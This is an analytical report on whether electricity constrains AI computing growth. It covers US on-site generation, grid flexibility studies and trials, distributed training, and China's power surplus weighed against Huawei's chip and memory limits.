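Construction progress is better evidence of whether on-site generation can replace a grid connection. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 on-site plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, 75% of that capacity had not reached the first stage of site work, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. About 13 GW was complete or under way, but the completed share had stayed at around 5%, or 2.5 GW.

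SemiAnalysis's newer figures come from equipment orders. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026, after the IEA's images were taken. At the Shackelford campus's ratio of generating equipment to IT power, 75 GW of equipment would support about 46 GW of IT power. That is enough for SemiAnalysis's forecast if the buyers can get permits, gas and workers in time.

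About 3 GW of American IT capacity was expected to be running on on-site power by the end of 2026. To reach SemiAnalysis's figure of 40 GW in 2028, that capacity would have to grow 3.7-fold each year. If it doubled every year instead, it would reach 12 GW in 2028 and 48 GW in 2030, so SemiAnalysis's figure looks too early. The IEA's range for 2030 looks low, because the plants complete or under way in February already came close to its lower end.

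Established companies have joined newcomers such as xAI in ordering on-site generation. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Google, which had avoided on-site gas for longer than its rivals, is installing 930 MW of turbines at an off-grid campus in Texas.

### Why most operators still want the grid

On-site power costs more than grid power. Spencer and Singh estimate that it costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a 1 GW data center running at 70% of capacity, the difference is about $740–980 million a year. An AI cloud company earning $10–12 billion from that site could afford the extra cost to open a year earlier, but would save a great deal by switching to the grid once it could connect.

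A permanent plant also makes the data center's owner responsible for work that a utility normally does. A 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines would have 400 engines, not counting spares. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a fleet of 500 would need more than 2,000 services a year, or almost 40 a week. If a utility's plant fails, other plants on the grid can make up the loss, but an isolated site has only its own reserves.

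Many developers therefore plan to use on-site plants until the grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, for speed or reliability, but describes it as a temporary solution. A grid connection could still be worth having even if it supplied much less power than the data center needs. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW site that has 1,200 MW of its own generation and can import 250 MW from the grid. If all the on-site generation failed, the site would have to replace or shed 750 MW.

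Drawing power directly from an existing plant can be quicker than building a new one, but it leaves less power for other grid customers. Texas had approved two such arrangements by May 2026. Both require the data centers to cut their use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT, so that the plants can return their full output to the grid.

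## Whether flexible use can free existing grid capacity

A data center that cuts its power use in peak hours could run on capacity that is idle outside those hours, without new power plants or lines. American grids have a lot of this capacity. In 22 regions, average demand from 2016 to 2024 was only about 53% of the peak.

### The Duke estimate

The best-known estimate of this spare room comes from Duke University. In February 2025, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, analyzed nine years of hourly demand in those 22 regions, which serve 95% of the country's peak load. Their method has four steps:

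1. Take each region's highest summer and winter demand since 2016 as the most it can serve in that season.
2. Add the same amount of new load to every hour.
3. Wherever the total exceeds the seasonal limit, cut the new load by the excess.
4. Divide the energy cut by the energy the new load would use at full power all year, and average the result over the nine years. Then adjust the new load until this curtailment rate reaches a chosen level.

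| Curtailment rate | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with any cut | Equivalent hours at zero power | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 22 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 44 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 88 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 438 | 4.5 hours |

A 1 GW site running all year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, and 0.25% of that is about 22 gigawatt-hours. The site could cut its use by this amount by shutting down completely for 22 hours, but the grid would rarely need a full shutdown. If the cut were spread over 85 hours, it would average about 260 megawatts, or 26% of the site's power.

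Some hours require much deeper cuts than the average. At the 0.25% level, about 35 of the 85 hours require a cut of more than a quarter, and 12 require more than half. Under this method, a region has no spare capacity in its hour of record demand, so the new load would have to stop drawing grid power entirely. A site that can cut its power by at most 25% therefore doesn't meet the study's conditions, although CFR describes the commitment as an average cut of 25% for two hours at a time.

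Norris and colleagues point out that their method ignores the reserves grids hold above their record peaks, which would make their 76 GW estimate too low. But SemiAnalysis finds that American reserves are now close to the required minimum, so counting them would probably add little to the estimate.

The 76 GW can also be used only once. It would cover more than eight years of growth at the pace of Berkeley Lab's central projection, but under SemiAnalysis's forecast, new data centers would use it up in 2028 or 2029.

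### Adding the limits of local lines

The Duke study leaves out transmission. A region can have plenty of generation while the lines into one county are full, and Norris and colleagues warn that the new load they estimate might not be able to connect without network upgrades. CFR's article nevertheless claims that about 100 GW could connect with no new delivery infrastructure.

Wu and colleagues included line limits in their November 2026 study. They placed three data centers on a modified standard test network with 118 connection points and 186 lines, then calculated the largest total data center capacity the network could host in every hour of a year. They required all the work to be completed and assumed that 40% of it consists of user requests that another site can handle in the same hour, 20% is batch work that can wait up to six hours, and 40% is fixed.

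Without flexibility, the network could host 4,635 MW. Moving requests between sites raised this by 5%, delaying batch work raised it by 21%, and doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains because user requests can move to a site whose lines have room, while batch work waits at its own site for a less congested hour.

This is good evidence that flexibility can relieve local lines as well as reduce the generation needed. The 34% figure is harder to apply to a real grid, because the model is given the whole year's demand in advance and the workload shares are assumptions. The data centers also shifted work throughout the year, which is a much larger commitment than 85 hours of cuts.

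### Field trials

Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centers' power use, has led the main published trials. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 256 GPUs in Phoenix in May 2025. On two days of high demand, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to recover. It limited the power of individual chips, paused some jobs and moved others onto fewer chips. Each job had a label for the maximum slowdown its user would accept, from none to 50%, and every job stayed within its limit.

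*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in London of faster and longer cuts in power use. It reports that a cluster of 96 GPUs reduced its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise order and sustained cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. In a separate American test, the team moved 10% of live user requests from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak.

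The trials show that the software works, but not that a national fleet would respond the same way. The London cluster drew 130 kW, so a 1 GW site would be about 7,700 times as large. The London jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch processing, which can all be delayed. In Phoenix, the software did not cut back real-time services. If such services use half of a site's power, the remaining workloads must halve their power use to reduce the site's total by 25%.

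The main uncertainty is how much computing can be delayed. EPRI estimates, cited by Norris and colleagues, attribute about 30% of a model's yearly energy use to training and 60% to answering users. Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity* gives a much lower estimate of flexible demand, at 3%. That figure is for 2030, according to EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026). Applying it to the 148 GW of American connection capacity that Berkeley Lab's projection implies for 2030 would give about 4 GW.

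Ember's figure is compatible with the trials because the test clusters ran mostly flexible AI jobs, while many of the world's data centers do not. Together they suggest that rescheduling work will free only a small part of the Duke study's 76 GW. The Duke study also counts a switch to on-site power as a cut in grid demand. *Behind-the-meter generation could deliver five times more grid relief* (2026) attributes its comparison of on-site generation with load shifting to Ember's analysis.

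### Non-firm connections on offer

Several grid companies already offer faster or larger connections to users who accept cuts. Since 2022, ERCOT has had an interim process that lets large users connect more megawatts if it can control their demand. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, runs a pilot called Flex Connect. The terms vary widely. The Dutch contract that guarantees power about 85% of the time allows up to 1,314 hours of interruption a year, 15 times as many as Duke's lowest level.

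Known uptake of flexible power use is small. ERCOT had registered more than 750 megawatts of controllable computing load by 2023, probably mostly from cryptocurrency miners, who lose little by stopping. One miner cut its load by up to 95% at peak times and in one month earned more from these cuts than from mining.

Among AI companies, Google has publicly done the most to make its power demand flexible. *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (Barnard, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Google had written 1 GW of flexible demand into contracts with five American utilities, about 1% of Duke's estimate at the 0.5% level. Weeks earlier, Google had told the Midwestern grid operator MISO that flexibility is finite and that operators should use it sparingly, mainly in or just before emergencies. *Google will pay you to use less power* (Cooter, 2026) describes a separate 1 GW program that pays people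 to turn off appliances. *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI is testing its own program for peak hours in Georgia.

More contracts are likely, because developers increasingly have to bring their own power or offer flexibility. *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* (Muthiah and Parmar, 2026), by two ICF consultants, says they must do one or the other in tight markets. But *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that utilities and developers were still looking for common operating rules as of June 2026.

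### The cost of idle chips

Operators have long resisted cutting their power use because chips cost far more than the electricity saved by idling them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that the buildings and servers for a 10 GW cluster cost about $240 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, each gigawatt costs about $550,000 an hour, while the electricity to run it costs about $60,000 an hour at the lowest industrial prices in Texas.

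A payment based on the price of electricity is far too small to persuade an AI company to stop its chips, but a faster grid connection is worth much more. An AI cloud company could earn $10–12 billion by opening a 1 GW site one year sooner. Losing 22 full hours a year would waste about $12 million of equipment time, and losing 5% of the year would waste about $240 million. The value of chip time explains why data centers rarely joined older flexibility programs, but it is a weak objection to a contract that saves a year of waiting.

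### Long shortages and batteries

The average cut in power use in the Duke study lasts about two hours, but the longest could last far more. The study also covers only periods of high demand. As grids rely more on wind and solar, shortages increasingly come when those sources produce little. These periods may not coincide with peak demand, and in cold, windless weather they can last for days.

Batteries handle short peaks well. A 4-gigawatt-hour battery could run a 1-gigawatt site for four hours, or cover the average 260-megawatt cut for about 15 hours, while the chips keep working at full speed. The operator also wouldn't have to decide which customers' jobs to slow down, a particular problem in buildings that several companies share.

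Running the site on batteries through a three-day shortage would take 72 gigawatt-hours of storage, about three-quarters of what American developers plan to add in 2026, if those batteries also last four hours. The battery also has to recharge between peaks, which is difficult if the grid is short of power around the clock. In a long shortage, a site needs on-site generators or has to stop. Stopping for three days would waste about $40 million of equipment time. A training run could probably tolerate the interruption more easily than a service with customers waiting.

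### Whether data centers will respond

CSIS's *Power Access for AI* acknowledges that planners will not grant service on the basis of flexibility they cannot verify, and proposes binding contracts, live measurements and an agreed procedure for each cut in power use. Madaeni (2026), in *For data centers, demand flexibility is a responsibility*, likewise argues that only a firm commitment will earn operators' trust. The CSIS paper's author advises Emerald AI, and the author of CFR's article founded the company, so much of the optimistic commentary comes from people with a stake in the idea.

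The risk depends on how many sites fail to cut their load at the same time. Duke's 0.25% curtailment level allows 13.3 GW of new load in PJM. If a tenth of that load stayed on during the hour of record demand despite an order to cut back, the grid would be short by 1.3 GW, about the output of one large reactor, which operators already prepare to lose. If half stayed on, the shortfall would be almost 7 GW. Penalties make such a failure less likely, but equipment that lets the operator disconnect a site is a stronger guarantee. The equipment has to reduce the load gradually, because a sudden large drop can destabilize the voltage.

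### Spreading one training run over many sites

A developer can also look for spare capacity in many places instead of one. In October 2025, Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of training data. The sites would then exchange their results and update all the copies together. Processing a batch would take about 4.8 seconds and the exchange about 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, or about 0.2% of the $240 billion for buildings and servers.

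Epoch AI still expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A single campus avoids the extra engineering, has fewer links that can fail, and needs permits in only one place. It can also run future training methods that need more communication between chips. Developers have kept building larger campuses, such as Microsoft's Fairwater, but some were already spreading training runs across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained across many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one. Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI.

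Spreading a training run across sites makes it easier to find grid connections, but it doesn't add generating capacity. In Epoch AI's design, the plant with the most spare capacity is in Maryland. It produces only 2% of its potential output because it runs only at peak times, when the local grid needs it. A data center there would still have to cut its power use during those hours. If the other sites took over its share of each batch, the whole run would slow by about 8% until the peak had passed.

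## Whether China's electricity becomes AI computing capacity

American developers buy turbines, accept interruptible contracts and split training runs between sites because the grid can't serve them quickly. Fishman told Energy Connects that getting a grid connection for a new data center in China is "a non-issue". Yet China still has far less AI computing capacity than the United States, and whether its electricity can change that depends mostly on how many chips it can get.

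### What abundant electricity offers

The clearest benefit is speed. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that Chinese developers routinely finish 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, largely free of power constraints, labor shortages and public protests. China's grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, so grid connections should stay quick.

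Cheap electricity saves little compared with the cost of an AI data center. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and cost about $6.4 billion, or $1.3 billion a year spread over five years. Running it at full load all year would use about 1.9 TWh, including cooling and losses. Electricity that was five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper would save about $100 million a year, or 8% of that yearly cost.

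Much of China's wind and solar power is in the west, while most of its data centers are in the east. The country can send electricity east over long-distance lines, or move computing west and send data over fiber. In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a program to move computing west to use the region's renewable energy and cooler climate, according to ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). Guizhou, a poor southwestern province, attracts developers with cheap land and cool weather, and new data centers must get 80% of their power from renewables, according to TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces*.

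The program matters because China's surplus electricity does not reach every city. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies said in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that Beijing, Shanghai and other eastern megacities have power supply difficulties and have restricted new data centers. Most Chinese data centers are still in or near those cities. A developer who wants quick power for a large site may have to build inland.

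Cheap power in western China has also led to many idle data centers. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames speculative overbuilding and competition between local governments. Everlyn and colleagues find that vacancy is high even though AI capacity is short, because the industry grew up serving many small customers, and buildings designed for them often suit AI poorly. At Horinger, for example, one of the three zones has too little cooling equipment for powerful AI chips.

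National supply should not be a problem this decade. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects Chinese data centers to use 479 TWh in 2030, slightly less than the growth in China's total electricity demand in 2025.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Abundant power also lets China compensate for less efficient chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that it does almost twice as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but draws 4.1 times the power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing. They concluded that chips, not power, are China's constraint.

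Horinger shows the same penalty at the scale of a data center. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's 170 MW of IT power supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists the Tennessee site at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August, or 0.85 kW each. The Chinese site therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power per unit of computing.

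| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |

The figures for Bayin Ulanqab, a campus that ByteDance may use, come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). American sites vary too, as New Carlisle shows, and comparing against Amazon's chips would cut the Chinese penalty to about 1.6.

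Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips at Horinger, so the total is an estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the site's power from cooling equipment in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the racks. The estimated total is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The 2.1 kW figure partly reflects assumptions about how much power each chip needs, but it agrees with the earlier analysis of CloudMatrix.

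Huawei's next chips may not reduce the penalty. Epoch AI expects a new building at Horinger, filled with the Ascend 950DT, to add 135 MW and only about 37,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. Part of the increase in power per H100-equivalent comes from how Epoch AI rates the chips. It uses 8-bit speed for the 950DT but 16-bit speed for the 910C, which cannot do 8-bit arithmetic natively.

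Horinger also grew more slowly than Colossus 2, even though grid power is easier to get in China. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building, with 42 MW of IT power, was running 20 months later. At Colossus 2, xAI went from clearing land to 239 MW in eight months and to 946 MW in 16. One building at Horinger was nearly complete in February 2025 but did not start operating until about May 2026. A chip shortage could explain the delay, but satellite images cannot confirm it.

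### The power China would need to match the United States

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, those shares give the United States about 14.4 million and China about 2 million, a gap of about 12.4 million.

Suppose China filled that gap with Ascend chips at Horinger's 2.1 kW each. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 1.3 times as much facility power as IT power, so the calculation is:

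> 12.4 million × 2.1 kW × 1.3 = about 34 GW

The 34 GW requirement is about 6% of the 543 GW of nameplate capacity that China added in 2025, or 22% of the roughly 154 GW of accredited capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, China would need only 14 GW, so using Ascend chips adds about 20 GW to the requirement. At the 3.6 kW implied for the 950DT, China would need 58 GW, or 38% of a year's accredited additions.

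But the American total is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 72% of them go to the United States, the country will have at least 31 million by the end of the year. Assuming China has about 3 million by then, it would need roughly 76 GW to match the United States, or about half of its accredited additions in 2025.

Other Chinese users would compete for that new capacity, but idle coal plants could meet much of the need. Electricity alone would not prevent China from catching up within a few years. China would have much more trouble getting the chips. Closing the 2025 gap would take about 16 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye.

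### Why Huawei cannot make enough chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. At the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share would be 6%.

If each Huawei AI chip needs 2.1–3.6 kW of IT power, the company's entire 2026 output would need about 2.4–4.1 GW of facility power. At the slower end of its 2025 pace, China added enough accredited capacity to supply that in about ten days.

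Memory is the immediate bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply data quickly enough to keep it busy. Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before American export controls took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its central estimate for the year shows how little Huawei can make with Chinese HBM:

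| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, if limited to Chinese HBM, could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding quickly, but Nvidia is growing too.

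The 1% figure is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because it leaves out smuggled memory and chips without HBM. Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory, accounts for about 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or more than 40% of the company's output. Repeating that in 2028 would raise the share to about 1.4%, but Huawei has announced no plans for more chips of this kind, and they suit a narrower range of work.

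More memory alone would not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced machines and can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei plans to overcome this by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030.

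### Smuggled, imported and rented chips

Foreign chips give China considerably more computing capacity than Huawei's output alone would. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. The two methods gave similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records offer some support for the estimate, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports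 from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

About 480,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents arrived in 2025. Huawei produced at most about 610,000 H100-equivalents that year, so smuggling may have added almost as much computing capacity as China's leading chipmaker. Smuggled Nvidia chips also use less power than Huawei's for the same work, which makes China's electricity surplus less important.

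Legal chip imports could increase China's computing capacity faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The H200 matches the H100 in processing speed, so the shipment would more than double China's end-of-2025 capacity. Running the chips would take about 4 GW of power.

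Both governments limit this trade. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licenses to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. After the United States relaxed the rule in July, China restricted H20 imports. Some H20s are still in use, including about 84,000 that Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists at a Huawei site in Wuhu.

Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity these companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips rented from Western cloud companies. All of this computing counts toward the host countries' capacity. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent abroad if China's power surplus were enough to provide the computing they want at home.

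### Chinese and American spending

SemiAnalysis counts over 24 GW of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. China thus has 43% as much data center capacity as the United States, but only about 14% as much AI computing capacity.

The difference in spending is much larger than the difference in gigawatts. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that pace they would spend $80 billion a year, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion in 2026. The Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, the largest spender.

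Company spending also understates China's total because the state funds some data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own, which reduces what they have to spend. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion national plan for data centers that would run mostly on Chinese chips. Even if China spent all of it in one year, that would be less than half of the American companies' total.

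Money probably limits China less than chips do. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, Huawei's whole 2026 output would cost $30 billion, well below what Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu alone are spending. They could buy more Chinese chips if Huawei could make them. Money could become a problem later, since all three companies spent more cash than they earned in the second quarter. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

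### The case for China's electricity advantage

Several American technology leaders expect electricity to matter more than these figures suggest. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). In January 2026, Musk said that the world outside China might soon produce more chips than it could turn on.

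Chinese state media make a similar argument. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in Zhengzhou, built by Sugon rather than Huawei. The Global Times, which published it, has a political interest in presenting China as self-sufficient. Still, estimates of Huawei's output do not cover the whole industry. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80%, so total Chinese output in 2026 may be closer to 1.1 million H100-equivalents than to the 880,000 estimated for Huawei alone.

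In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited a reported target of 400,000 Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips for that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. This is a good reason to expect Chinese output to exceed forecasts. It is weaker evidence about production after 2026, because Huawei relied on foreign memory and TSMC-made processors, both acquired despite export controls.

Huawei could still improve faster than Epoch AI expects. It presented accelerated chip plans in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Its systems are also more competitive for work that depends on moving data quickly from memory. Huawei's projected output in 2028 is 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% when measured by processing speed. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents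 in 2030, at least 12 times its projected output in 2028.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly plans to use Huawei chips on a large scale. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the company plans a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the company wants at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, probably for the same site.

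Those chips would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger has now. At the power per chip that Epoch AI expects in Horinger's new building, they would need around 370 MW, little more than a third of the planned site's power. Filling a 1 GW site would take about 430,000 chips, more than all the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026. The finished campus would have about a fifth of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in August. The project shows that China can find gigawatt sites for AI, but how much computing it adds will depend on the number of chips.

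### The chip supply at which electricity would favor China

China's electricity gives it an advantage over the United States only if China adds more new chips each year than the American grid could power. That grid can spare at most 7–8 GW a year for data centers, enough to run about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency.

China's chip supply would have to be much larger for its electricity to put it ahead in yearly additions of AI computing capacity. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 7–8 GW runs about 6.8 million H100-equivalents. If the United States relied entirely on its grid, China would need more than that number each year to add capacity faster. If American developers instead build the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026, using on-site generation and flexible contracts, China would need about 19 million.

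| New chips a year (H100-equivalents) | Facility power needed in China | Effect of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 million (Huawei, 2026) | 2.4 GW | Little advantage, because chips are too scarce |
| 2.7 million | 7–8 GW | China can power more Ascend chips than the American grid could |
| 6.8 million | 19 GW | China adds as much as a United States limited to spare grid power |
| 19 million | 52 GW | China adds as much as a United States that builds 21 GW |

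Electricity would therefore begin to give China an advantage in adding AI capacity once it could obtain about 7 million H100-equivalents a year, eight times Huawei's 2026 output. All Chinese chipmakers may produce about 1.1 million in 2026, and smuggling could add half a million if it continues at the 2025 rate. Three million legally imported H200s would raise the total to about 4.6 million, which is still about a third less than the 7 million needed.

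The threshold also rises as American chips become more efficient. If their efficiency improves by 40% a year, 7–8 GW of new power will run about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei's 12–18 million in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario would fall short unless American grid additions shrink, other Chinese chipmakers grow quickly or the United States allows large exports.

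## How much electricity explains in each country

About 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Yet China is adding power plants about ten times as fast as the United States. Grid growth alone cannot explain where AI capacity is today, though a slow grid could still reduce a country's total, delay its data centers or push them into other regions.

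### Measuring national shares

Epoch AI published these estimates in October 2026, using customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18% by number of chips, so the average chip in China does about half as much computing as the average chip elsewhere.

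Starting the count in 2022 leaves out very little. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since then. At that rate, the chips that existed at the start of 2022 made up less than 1% of the total four years later.

Other methods give different shares because they count different things:

| Method | What it counts | United States | China |
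|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production data, since 2022 | Chips by the country they end up in | 72% | About 10% |
| Cluster count, May 2025 | Known AI clusters by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership | Chips by the company that owns them | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

The cluster count covers only sites that researchers could identify, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds. China's true share could still be above or below 15%, because the count also misses American clusters. The share may also have changed since May 2025. Official Nvidia exports to China have since paused for long periods, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

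Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that owns them, even if another company rents them or they run abroad, so ownership is a poor guide to location. The American figure in the table covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025, so the full American share is higher.

The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to a world total of 20 million would raise China's share from 5% to about 8%, closing most of the gap with the customs estimate. Smuggling may also have grown. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.1–1.5 kW of facility power each, that is roughly 1–1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 but well above its median.

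The American share of new computing capacity is still rising. According to 何, it was 78% in the first half of 2026. If those six months accounted for a third of all the capacity sold since 2022, the American share before then was about 69%. If electricity were the binding constraint, we would expect chips to go abroad for lack of American power, and the rising share is evidence against that. But customs records count chips on arrival, so some of them may still be waiting in warehouses for a grid connection.

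### Why grid growth does not predict these shares

The United States has the most AI capacity, but its grid is not the fastest-growing by any reasonable measure. It has about seven times China's AI capacity, although China added ten times as much nameplate generating capacity in 2025. The United States therefore has more than 70 times as much AI capacity per gigawatt added, and about 28 times as much relative to growth in electricity demand.

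A regression across countries would not reveal much more. Across the United States, China and the European Union, the correlation between share of AI capacity and growth in electricity demand in 2025 is about −0.2, assuming the EU's share is 5%. Without China it is +1, but any two points lie on a straight line. Adding smaller countries would help little because their shares are tiny and uncertain. The observations would also not be independent, because five American companies decide where most of the world's chips go.

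Export controls and capital also distort the comparison. The country with the fastest grid growth is also the main target of American export controls, so a regression would confuse the effect of the controls with the effect of the grid. Capital is concentrated in the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies account for about two-thirds of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments will spend on data centers in 2026. That fraction is much closer to the American share of AI capacity than any measure of grid growth is. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since utilities build power plants partly to supply the data centers they expect.

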